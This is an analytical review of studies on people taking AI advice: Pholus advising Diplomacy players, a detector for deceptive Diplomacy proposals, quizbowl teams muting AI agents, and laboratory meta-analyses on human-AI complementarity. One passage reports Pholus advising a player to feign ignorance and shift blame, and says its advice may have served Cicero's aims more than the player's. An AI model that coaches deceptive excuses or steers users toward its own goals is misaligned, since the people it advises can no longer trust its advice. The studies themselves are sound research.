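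Agreement of 70% is compatible with an acceptance rate of 32.6% because the two figures measure different things. Agreement is the share of single orders that match the AI's recommendations, for whatever reason. Acceptance is a form of adoption, which means taking up an AI suggestion after seeing it, so a player who has already entered the recommended order has nothing left to adopt. Acceptance also seems to apply to a whole set of moves, since Gu and colleagues recommend the agreement measure for cases where players reject the complete set but follow parts of it. A novice who independently chose two of three recommended orders, and then changed nothing, would show 67% agreement and no acceptance.

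Players who barely knew the rules began surprisingly close to a superhuman player's choices. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because the sets compared contained only 2.5 orders on average and a unit often has just one or two sensible orders. Some may also have arisen because the orders that novices entered could influence Pholus's advice. Comparing players' orders with advice calculated on turns when they could not see it would show how much overlap arises without any influence, but Gu and colleagues report no such figure.

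They conclude from the fall in agreement that novices did not follow the advice blindly. This seems right, since a player who copied the advice would finish at 100% agreement. But it is unclear why agreement fell. The novices might have judged the advice to be wrong, or an ally might have persuaded them to do something else during the negotiation. The advice could also have changed while the player's orders stayed the same.

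### Two decisions

Advice can matter even when a player does not accept it, as in one opening by a player controlling Austria. The player was considering the Balkan Gambit, an attempt to take Serbia and Greece that assumed Italy and Russia would cooperate. Pholus recommended the Hedgehog, a more defensive opening. The player combined the two, allying with Italy against Turkey while using the unit in Vienna to guard against a Russian attack through Galicia.

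Austria starts with three units. If only the order for Vienna matched the advice, agreement was one third and equivalence was zero, so the advice would be counted as rejected in a tally of acceptances. Yet the player seems to have followed the most important part of the advice, to stop relying on Russia's goodwill. This is uncertain because the player was also negotiating with Italy and might have become more cautious about Russia anyway.

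In the fifth game, a player controlling Italy ignored the advice. Italy had just captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn, because Russia had more units nearby. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested feigning ignorance and shifting the blame, with lines such as "I thought you were lying". The player instead asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, to support Italy's unit there. Turkey agreed, and Italy held the city.

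This override was a modest success, because the player could have sent Russia the excuse as well as asking Turkey for help, and nobody knows whether the excuse would have worked. But the player noticed that the problem was military, and that a message to Turkey could solve it while a message to Russia probably could not. The player needed an alternative, and enough knowledge of the game to find it, to reject the advice well.

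### Whether the advice helped

Gu and colleagues estimated the value of the advice with a linear regression that predicted how many supply centres a player gained or lost in a turn. The inputs included the player's country, the number of turns played, whether the player was a novice, and the type of advice. The regression was regularised, which pulls the estimates towards zero so that the model does not fit noise.

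Having no advice had a small negative effect, with a coefficient of about −0.05, or one fewer supply centre every 20 turns. Over the average player's 26 turns, this would add up to about 1.3 centres. Suggested moves had a small positive effect, and moves and messages together had the largest. Messages alone had a negative effect.

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a margin of error for any of these numbers, and the ranking may not be reliable. In the first version of the paper, Gu and colleagues wrote that message advice alone did not differ from no advice and might even do harm. The later version mentions only the harm, based on the same 12 games. The 1,070 turns are also far from independent, because they come from 41 people and one player's gain is often another's loss.

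Assigning advice at random each turn strengthens the design because the same person plays both with and without help. But in Diplomacy the benefits of a move often come later. If Pholus recommends moving an army into position and the army captures a supply centre two turns later, when the player has no advice, the regression counts the capture towards the turn without advice. A player can also remember a plan after it leaves the screen. Both effects would usually make the advice look less valuable than it is.

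The evidence that Pholus let novices compete with veterans is weaker. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, one novice was eliminated, and the novices in the other four finished with more supply centres than they started with. Normally three or four of the seven players are eliminated by the end. If every player had an even chance of surviving, at most one of five would be eliminated about 19% of the time. Novices presumably have worse odds, so the result is somewhat encouraging. But the type of advice changed every turn, so it is not clear how much of this advice these novices received.

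Cicero won eight of the 12 games, which Gu and colleagues describe as dominating. If each of the 41 players took one seat, Cicero had the other 43 of the 84. Were every seat equally likely to win, Cicero would be expected to win about six games, and it would win eight or more about a fifth of the time. The stronger evidence of Cicero's superiority comes from 24 earlier games without advice, in which it had 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 times, compared with about 14 expected. Comparing the two sets of games can't establish that Pholus narrowed the gap, because the players were different and 12 games are too few. The results also show no sign of complementarity. A player who copied every suggestion would have played much as Cicero does, and Cicero without a human partner still did better than the people it was advising. However, the players saw suggested moves only about half the time.

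### Whether reading advice is enough

Gu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that just reading advice can be advantageous even if players do not follow it. If so, acceptance rates would badly understate how much an adviser influences people. The claim rests on the contrast between low acceptance and better results, which has another explanation. The regression compares turns with advice to turns without it, so its estimate blends two effects:

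effect of being shown advice = share accepted × effect when accepted + share not accepted × effect of only reading it

Suppose that showing players suggested moves gains them 0.05 supply centres per turn, and that they accept the suggestions on one turn in five. If accepted advice gains them 0.25 centres on average on those turns, it accounts for the whole gain, and advice they read but don't accept adds nothing. An average of 0.25 is quite plausible, since a single good order can capture a centre.

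To test whether players benefit from reading the advice, apart from following the moves it recommends, researchers could give some players information, such as which provinces Pholus predicts a neighbour will attack, but no recommended moves. Any improvement would then have to come from what they read. Comparing the turns when players rejected the advice with the turns when they had none would not show this, because people are more likely to reject advice when they already have a good plan and would do well anyway.

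The messages offer some indirect support. Gu and colleagues compared Pholus's suggestions with what players wrote by converting each message into a diagram of who does what to whom and scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. Many pairs scored highly. For example, one player turned the suggestion "bounce in Galicia again?" into a full sentence with the same meaning, and the pair scored 0.74. They conclude that many of the messages players sent were minor variations on the advice, although players formally accepted very few of the suggestions.

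But the score is a crude measure of similarity in meaning. One pair scored 0.56 when both the suggestion and the player's message refused a request because the army had to block France in Burgundy. Another scored 0.55, although Pholus suggested warning Turkey about a Russian attack and the player wrote about defending Marseilles. Neither a high score nor a high agreement rate proves that the advice influenced the player.

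The players' comments fit the idea that advice can inform players even when they don't accept it. In a survey after each game, many found the suggested moves helpful. Veterans said the moves offered "some interesting ideas" and often matched their own, which helps to explain why they accepted so few. They thought the advice could be short-sighted in complicated positions, where it did not account for how allies would work together. The suggested messages were useful for quick, simple exchanges but often clashed with a player's alliances. Some players nevertheless regretted not using them more.

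About half of the players' opponents were copies of Cicero, and Pholus showed what Cicero would do in the player's position, so an observant player could have learned from the advice how those opponents play. Reading the advice would not help in this way elsewhere.

### Why the moves were better than the messages

The 24 earlier games come from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether Cicero wins by talking or by planning. The researchers recorded each person's intended orders before negotiation and compared them with the final ones. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient carried out a suggested action they had not originally planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9% of its attempts.

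Participants may have resisted Cicero also because it was a computer, and not only because of its poor writing. They knew that some of their opponents were computers and became good at identifying them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken commitments in only 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These last two rates are rough because only about half of the broken commitments that the software detected were real.

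Wongkamjan and colleagues also had seven copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games. Three copies in each game could communicate, using ordinary language, messages restricted to game actions, or random messages from old games. Cicero gained 2.8 more supply centres as France than as Russia (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6), while the best form of communication added only 0.2 centres over random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). People may respond to messages quite differently, so this does not show that talk between them is useless. But Cicero's strength evidently did not depend on the content of its messages, so an adviser built from it would probably give better advice about moves than about messages.

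Many of Pholus's messages went to copies of Cicero, which people persuaded in only 8.6% of attempts in the 2024 games, so even excellent wording could have achieved little. Pholus also could not consider a player's broader goals, such as staying allied with Germany. When a player showed interest in an alliance, Pholus sometimes recommended attacking the prospective ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice served Cicero's intentions more than the player's.

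When an AI writes the messages but a person gives the orders, the two may not match. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was doing. Pholus controls only the suggested message. If a player sends a promise that Pholus wrote and then orders something else, the player breaks the promise and their reputation suffers. This may partly explain why message advice did best alongside move advice and worst alone, although with so little data the difference could also be due to chance.

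### Warning players about lies

Members of the same group have since worked on advice that leaves the choice of move entirely to the player. In the University of Maryland's *Advancing AI to Spot Deceit with Diplomacy*, the project's leader, Jordan Boyd-Graber, describes the aim as "a copilot over your shoulder" that points out when something looks suspicious. The funder, the American defence research agency DARPA, calls such interruptions "friction". Its *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* gives examples such as asking users whether they have explored other options.

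Human players could use help detecting lies. In the 2024 games, they sent 45 deliberate lies to other people. The recipients marked 162 messages from people as lies but caught only five of the 45.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a detector for proposals that sound too good to be true. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given combination of orders. Suppose Austria asks Italy to make a certain move and promises a move in return. The detector calculates three quantities:

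bait = Italy's prospects if both do as proposed − Italy's prospects if Italy keeps its own plan and Austria does as promised

switch = Italy's prospects if both do as proposed − Italy's prospects if Italy does as asked and Austria betrays it

edge = Austria's prospects if it betrays an Italy that did as asked − Austria's prospects if it makes the same move against an Italy that kept its own plan

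In an invented example, Italy's prospects are 0.20 if it keeps its own plan, 0.30 if both sides do as proposed, and 0.10 if Austria betrays it. The bait, which is Italy's gain from the deal, is 0.10, and the switch, which is its loss if Austria breaks the deal, is 0.20. Austria's prospects from the treacherous move rise from 0.20 to 0.35 when Italy does as asked, so the edge, which is Austria's motive to betray, is 0.15. A classifier that combines these three numbers with the wording of the message is used to decide whether to flag the message.

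Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had labelled as lies. It caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one honest message. Llama 3.1, a general language model, caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, too many for a player to check in ten minutes. Human reviewers also checked the detector's warnings on a larger collection that included games with Cicero. They compared the senders' promises with their orders and judged 73% of the warnings correct.

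The detector can evaluate only explicit proposals. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no specific moves; these included false excuses and feigned loyalty. A player could therefore take its warnings seriously but should not treat an unflagged message as safe, a mistake that automation bias makes more likely. Wongkamjan and colleagues have not yet tested the detector with people during a game, so it is unknown whether players would heed its warnings or become less suspicious of unflagged messages.

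## Trivia teams that choose when to let an AI answer

Diplomacy players saw Pholus's suggestions before anything happened on the board, so they could always choose whether to adopt or ignore them. People can also delegate to an AI, which means letting it act without first seeing its output, as they do when they leave a software agent to run by itself. They then have to judge in advance how reliable the AI will be, because they can't yet judge the answer itself.

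In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed the same people doing both. The researchers ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, in June 2025, one in person and one online. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team drafted two agents at a time. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn which ones were good by watching them.

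Each match had 20 "tossup" questions. A moderator read out clues that went from obscure to easy, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer given before the question ended lost the team 5 points and barred all its members from answering that question. Teammates could not confer on tossups or take back an AI's answer. Their only control over the agent was to mute it between questions, which stopped it from answering tossups for the rest of the match.

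The team that wins a tossup receives a "bonus" of three related questions worth 10 points each. The players confer and record an answer, then see an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two agents. They then give their final answer. Muted agents still advise on bonuses, so a team that distrusts an agent's timing can still use its knowledge.

Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. The 387 are actually recorded tossup responses, each with a note of whether the agents were muted. Teams muted an agent about 150 times.

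### Muting an agent

In one match, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the moderator had read as far as a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent. Across the tournaments, 29.4% of the AIs' tossup answers were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'.

An agent that is right 70.6% of the time can still be worth having. Ignoring the bonus, each answer gains an average of 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5, or about 5.6 points, and an agent breaks even if it is right a third of the time. Muting helps if the agent is far worse than usual on the day's theme, or if a teammate would have answered correctly a few clues later. Teams seem to have had some sense of this, since an agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they muted it, and they muted agents up to 30% more on themes where the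 agents struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning.

Gor and colleagues tested whether muting helped by estimating what each team would have scored on tossups with its agents left on. They also worked out the best muting policy, given full knowledge of the questions and of how the agents would behave. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting and captured 79% of the best possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost points its agents would have won. These estimates are rough because nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly after an agent's early mistake. They also leave out the bonus questions, where the winner of a tossup can earn another 30 points.

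Teams muted their agents at the best moment only 9% of the time, too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time. The early mutings were 9.8 questions too early on average, almost half a match. Gor and colleagues also write that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, but their other figures make this impossible. The early mutings can make the overall average only 0.18 × 9.8, or about 1.8 questions, too early, and the late ones reduce that. If the average muting was instead 3.4 questions too late, the late ones were about seven questions late. That would fit the paper's statement that late mutings missed the best moment by less than early ones did, so the most likely explanation is a sign error. Teams usually waited too long to mute their agents, although Gor and colleagues take the 3.4 figure as evidence that they gave up on them prematurely.

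Some delay was unavoidable, because teams had to see an agent make mistakes to learn that it was unreliable. Precise timing also matters less than one might infer from the 9%. An agent muted four questions late is still silent for most of a 20-question match, which helps explain how teams with such poor timing captured 79% of the gain.

QANTA's *Human Rules* for the 2026 tournament add an option between letting an AI agent buzz on its own and keeping it silent. Players may watch the agent's confidence as the moderator reads and buzz on its behalf, which lets them control when it answers but not what it answers.

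### The nitrogen question

One bonus question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine on the periodic table. Boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen, which was the players' first answer. An agent called RodeRunner used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87%. The players kept nitrogen and scored 10 points. They would have switched to a wrong answer if they had gone by the confidence scores. Even without knowing the periodic table, they could have followed RodeRunner's method and corrected its arithmetic.

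Over all the bonus questions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two agents at random would have scored 59.4%, and always knowing which agent to believe would have scored 77.6%. The teams beat both scores, so they showed complementarity, which the Diplomacy games did not. However, the 42.8% may understate what the players could do alone, because first answers earned no points and teams had little reason to work hard on them.

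Much of the improvement came on questions where the players had no first answer or little confidence in it. These were about half the cases, and in them the players took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. One team liked to say "AI, take the wheel" when it did this. Of all final answers, 92.3% matched that of at least one of the two AI agents, though the players had often reached the same answer first.

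Gor and colleagues report under-reliance in 3.9% of cases where the players' first answer was wrong (39 of 998) and over-reliance in 1.7% of cases where it was right (11 of 666). They give slightly lower rates of 3.7% and 1.5% in the conference proceedings.

The denominators add up to 1,664, although there were only 1,440 decisions. The 666 also include 604 cases in which at least one agent agreed with the players' right answer, so the players had little reason to change it. In the 62 cases where neither agent agreed, teams gave up the right answer eight times, or 12.9%. That rate is a better measure of how often these players abandon a right answer when their advisers are wrong, and it is still fairly low.

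Neither rate covers teams that rightly abandoned their own answer but then chose the wrong agent. Players who did not know the answer picked the right agent's answer 83.3% of the time. Agents also sometimes influence teams before anyone settles on an answer. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describe a question about capital cities where teams that had discussed Luxembourg City, the right answer, shifted towards the agents' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels. If a team had discussed Luxembourg City without recording it, the switch would not count as over-reliance.

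In 5.5% of cases, apparently a share of all decisions, the final answer was right although the players' first answer and both agents' answers had been wrong. In some of these cases, players may have discovered the answer by correcting an agent's flawed explanation, as they could have done with RodeRunner's. In others, a teammate whom the team had first overruled may have had the right answer. A few could be marking errors, because software graded the agents' answers and may have rejected a correct one with unusual wording. Gor and colleagues do not say how many cases were of each kind.

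### When one AI confirms a mistake

Suppose the players had first answered carbon. RodeRunner would have agreed with them, and only Magicarp would have been right. In 31 cases like this, where one agent repeated the players' mistake and the other had the right answer, teams kept the mistake 20 times, or 64.5%. (The proceedings give 60.7%.) Confident players kept it in 17 of 21 cases. When neither agent backed the wrong answer, teams kept it in only 19 of 967 cases. About half of the under-reliance therefore came from the first 31 cases.

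Teams were more likely to keep a wrong first answer when they were confident in it, even without a second adviser to confirm it. Confident teams kept the wrong answer in 30 of 178 cases, compared with 9 of 820 for unsure teams. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern in 206 trials with 27 people, who adopted a differing AI answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest.

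Gor and colleagues call the effect of the agreeing agent confirmation bias, which seems too harsh. Their figures imply at least 183 cases in which the players were right, one agent agreed with them and the other did not. In another 31 cases, the dissenting agent was right. A team that always kept its answer when one agent agreed with it would have been right in at least 85% of these 214 cases. Teams that follow this rule will do well overall and fail in exactly the cases that make up the 64.5%.

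The rule is weaker if the advisers share their sources of error. Several of the agents ran on versions of the same model, GPT-4o, so two of them could agree because they made the same mistake. People seem to respond to agreement even when it doesn't make the advice more likely to be right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Its advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched, but people who could see that they matched followed the advice more.

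An adviser who agrees with people can also help them keep a right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict facts such as a stranger's income from a short profile, with advice from several AIs. Participants who had the right answer kept it 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three AIs disagreed with them, and 60% to 75% of the time when one of the three agreed. A second adviser who agrees with a person therefore makes it easier to resist the first, which is useful only when the person is right.

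### The explanations people trust

One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams chose the answers they did. In 375 of the 682 revised answers in this tally, the team took an answer that both agents shared, and it was right every time. That perfect record is partly an artefact, since the tally excludes cases where the players and both agents were all wrong. The other 307 choices had these grounds, with counts calculated from the published percentages:

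| Basis for the choice | Choices | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Players' own knowledge | 231 | 91% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83% |
| No clear basis | 22 | 50% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| An agent's confidence score | 11 | 55% |

Gor and colleagues conclude that in disagreements, the agents' confidence was little better than chance for picking the right answer, but teams relied on it for only 11 choices, six of them correct. The conclusion is still plausible. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, describes an earlier study from the same group in which the AI overestimated its chances of being right. And even if each agent gives its better answers higher scores, an answer that RodeRunner scores at 93% isn't necessarily more likely to be right than one that Magicarp scores at 87%.

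Explanations were more useful, though players did not always trust the right ones. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the agent was right and whether the players chose its answer. The best predictor of a right answer was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, which predicted correctness 76% of the time. Coherent reasoning predicted it 72% of the time. The players' choices tracked more superficial features, such as quotation marks (70%) and similarity to the wording of the question (63% to 66%). Citing specific clues as evidence was the only leading predictor of both correctness and the players' choices.

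The gap is probably smaller than measured. GPT-4o rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have rated some highly because it recognised the right answer. It is also reasonable for players to look for quotation marks, since an explanation that cites a clue will often quote it. In one match, Magicarp agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer at 80%. The players switched to the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

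### Why these players kept more control

The participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment often abandoned right answers, while the trivia players rarely did. The tasks were very different, and a guess about a stranger's income is easier to give up than a fact one remembers. But the players also had advantages that people who receive advice often lack. They averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience, and their own knowledge settled most of the choices in the table above. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. They also soon learned whether an agent had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned which AI to trust only with such feedback.

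The stakes were real but modest, with $150 for each winning team and some pride among people who take trivia seriously. Muting gave teams control over tossups, where they could not review an agent's answer before it counted, but it doesn't explain how they handled the bonuses. Every team played under the same conditions, so the study cannot show how much any of these advantages contributed. Expertise alone was evidently not enough, since teams of middling skill best balanced the two kinds of error, while some strong teams rejected too much good advice and some weak ones accepted too much bad advice.

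The 2026 rules give players a reason to work on their own answer first. A correct bonus answer is worth 10 points if the team does not look at the AIs' answers and 5 if it does. At the 2025 averages, a team would earn about 4.3 points per question if it never looked and about 4.1 if it always did, so teams do best by looking only when they doubt their own answer.

The 2025 results depend heavily on the questions. The question writers wanted questions that neither humans nor AIs could easily answer alone, and tried to make each side's strengths cover the other's weaknesses. Humans and AIs can complement each other much more easily on such a set than on one where both fail on the same questions. Even so, 45% of the bonus questions were clearly harder for the humans, and only 11% were clearly harder for the AIs.

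The agents were between 30% and 80% accurate, and they used models that are now much weaker than the best available. With a stronger agent, players would have fewer mistakes to correct, as happened in correspondence chess. They would also have fewer chances to learn where the agent goes wrong, so they might take longer to mute it on the rare theme it handles badly.

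## Laboratory experiments on joint accuracy and the presentation of advice

The trivia teams did better with their agents than either would have done alone. In most laboratory research, the average result is less encouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

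The experiments used different tasks and scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into a standard unit, Hedges' g:

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula adds a slight correction for small samples. A positive g means complementarity, and a negative g means the pair did worse than its better member.

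The pooled g was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a person and an AI together would score 2.3 points below the better of the two alone. They would score 6.4 points above people alone (g = 0.64). The advice usually helped the person who received it, but leaving the task to the better of the two would usually have helped more.

These averages predict little about any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance in sampling.

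### When the person is the stronger party

Human-AI pairs did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this reversal with an earlier study that changed only the task, keeping the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same.

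| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

As with the hypothetical reviewer of 100 cases, a useful comparison is someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random share of disagreements. That person can expect to score:

joint accuracy = person's accuracy + share switched × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

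For the fake reviews, switching to the AI's answer at random in 78% of disagreements gives 69% accuracy, exactly what the participants scored. They may have switched less often and chosen well when to switch, but we can explain the three accuracies without assuming that. For the birds, random switching can only produce a score between 73% and 81%. Participants scored 90%, so they must have recognised many of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

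Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but some of the reversal would appear even if it were false, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Suppose that in both tasks people switch to the AI's answer 60% of the time when only the AI is right and 20% of the time when only they are right, and that they and the AI make errors independently. They would score about 85% on the birds, four points above the better of the two working alone, and about 72% on the fake reviews, one point below it. The same quality of judgement would produce a gain in one task and a loss in the other because a person who is much weaker than the AI has to accept much of its advice just to match its accuracy.

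The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a judge or a radiologist often does, g was −0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, g was 0.19 (interval −0.09 to 0.48), but this estimate rests on only 34 comparisons and could easily be zero.

AI assistance can fail to produce complementarity even when it does not worsen performance. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of checking whether published results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams but no better than human-only teams.

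### What participants could learn

Unlike a trivia team, which found out within seconds whether an agent was right, most participants in the pooled experiments never found out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each decision). Only ten of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

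Berger and colleagues then estimated g separately for experiments with and without feedback, and for those that also explained the AI's advice:

| Design | Comparisons | Estimated g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

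Feedback and explanations might work together because people can see from an explanation which features of a case the AI relied on, and learn from feedback whether relying on those features led to the right answer. After enough cases, they may notice that one kind of explanation tends to accompany mistakes. Without feedback, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

The evidence for this is weak. The only clear result in the table is the loss in experiments with explanations but no feedback. Both estimates for experiments with feedback are compatible with a moderate loss, and the most favorable estimate rests on 24 comparisons. In experiments without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference.

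The comparison is also between different studies, since none of the 74 varied feedback at random. Researchers who give feedback may also choose easier tasks, pay people for accuracy or pick a better-matched AI. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. This is reassuring, but it cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

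Feedback also has to show people what went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players decided how many of their five aircraft would guard their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. They could see the score but were not told which decisions had affected it.

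Results depended mostly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players who kept the same defence often delayed their attack instead, although the timing of the attack mattered much less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser, for their losses.

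That conclusion is tentative because no comparison group received feedback on each decision, so the delay may not have caused the mistakes. Many players who had used the adviser's defensive timing also did change it after a bad game, and the "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. But most real decisions resemble this game more than trivia. For example, an employer who rejects an applicant never learns how the applicant would have performed.

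### What participants could know

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that many experiments cannot show that people decide badly. To call a decision flawed, researchers must compare it with the best decision the participant could have made with the information provided. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain is likely has not made a mistake if no rain falls.

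A decision task has a best answer only if participants have some idea of how often each outcome occurs, how the AI's output relates to the outcome, and how the researcher will score their decisions. Hullman and colleagues use the example of booking a flight that may be delayed. Suppose booking a punctual flight earns 10 points, booking a delayed one loses 40, and not booking scores zero. If p is the chance of a delay, the expected score from booking is 10(1 − p) − 40p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. A participant who has not heard about the penalty might reasonably book any flight that is more likely than not to be on time. At a 30% chance of delay, that participant would book and an informed one would not, even though both reasoned correctly about the problem they thought they faced.

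Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition.

The objection does not change the accuracies in the meta-analysis, which are what the pairs scored regardless of what the participants had been told. But it weakens explanations that attribute the shortfall to bias, and it exposes a flaw in the usual measure of over-reliance. A participant who knows only that the AI is right in 80% of cases, and cannot judge the cases themselves, should follow it every time. Their rate of over-reliance will then be 100%, because they follow the AI in every case where it is wrong.

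### Combining separate answers

If people are poor at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, a rule might be used instead. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested such rules with questions on science, long texts, factual claims and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people with no special expertise answered the questions and stated their confidence, without either seeing the other's answers. The rules used the AI's answer by default and the people's when the AI was unsure.

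On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the people 49.9%. The best rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from luck.

The possible improvement was small because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect rule would have scored about 78%. The actual rule captured less than a twentieth of that improvement, mainly because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Yet these questions included some of the most promising cases for cooperation, such as a set in which people were good at noticing social manipulation and the AI was good at noticing technical threats.

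A stronger model would presumably leave fewer questions that only people can answer, and human experts might answer more of those questions than these participants did. In either case, a person or a system would still have to recognise which questions those are.

### Explanations and stated confidence

People who see advice before deciding may judge it better if they also see the reasons for it, because reasons that make no sense are a sign that the advice is probably wrong. Early experiments seemed to support this, since people often did better with an explained recommendation than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in the studies they reviewed was much more accurate than the participants. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy simply by making people defer more, though they would still have done worse than the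 AI alone.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation.

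In all three tasks, the pairs were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. For the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone. With beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. But with book reviews, the AI's mistakes were mostly obvious to people, and explanations helped them reject wrong advice.

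Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each wrong answer in the same style as the argument for the right one, so participants could be misled by an argument they found well made. The quality of an explanation helps people judge an answer only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations.

These results also complicate the case for combining explanations with feedback. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and paid them extra for beating the AI's score. The human-AI pairs did well with both feedback and explanations, but they did equally well without the explanations. At least in these tasks, the explanations did not cause the gain. It may have come from the feedback, the payments or the use of an AI that was no better than the people.

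The experiment also cannot show how much stated confidence contributed, because everyone who received advice saw it. In the meta-analysis, neither confidence nor explanations made a significant difference to joint performance. Confidence is useful only if it is higher when the AI is right. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their AI's confidence scores to meet this condition, and seven of its eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews were in the half with the lower scores. The scores in Xu and colleagues' study were much less informative, as were those of the trivia agents.

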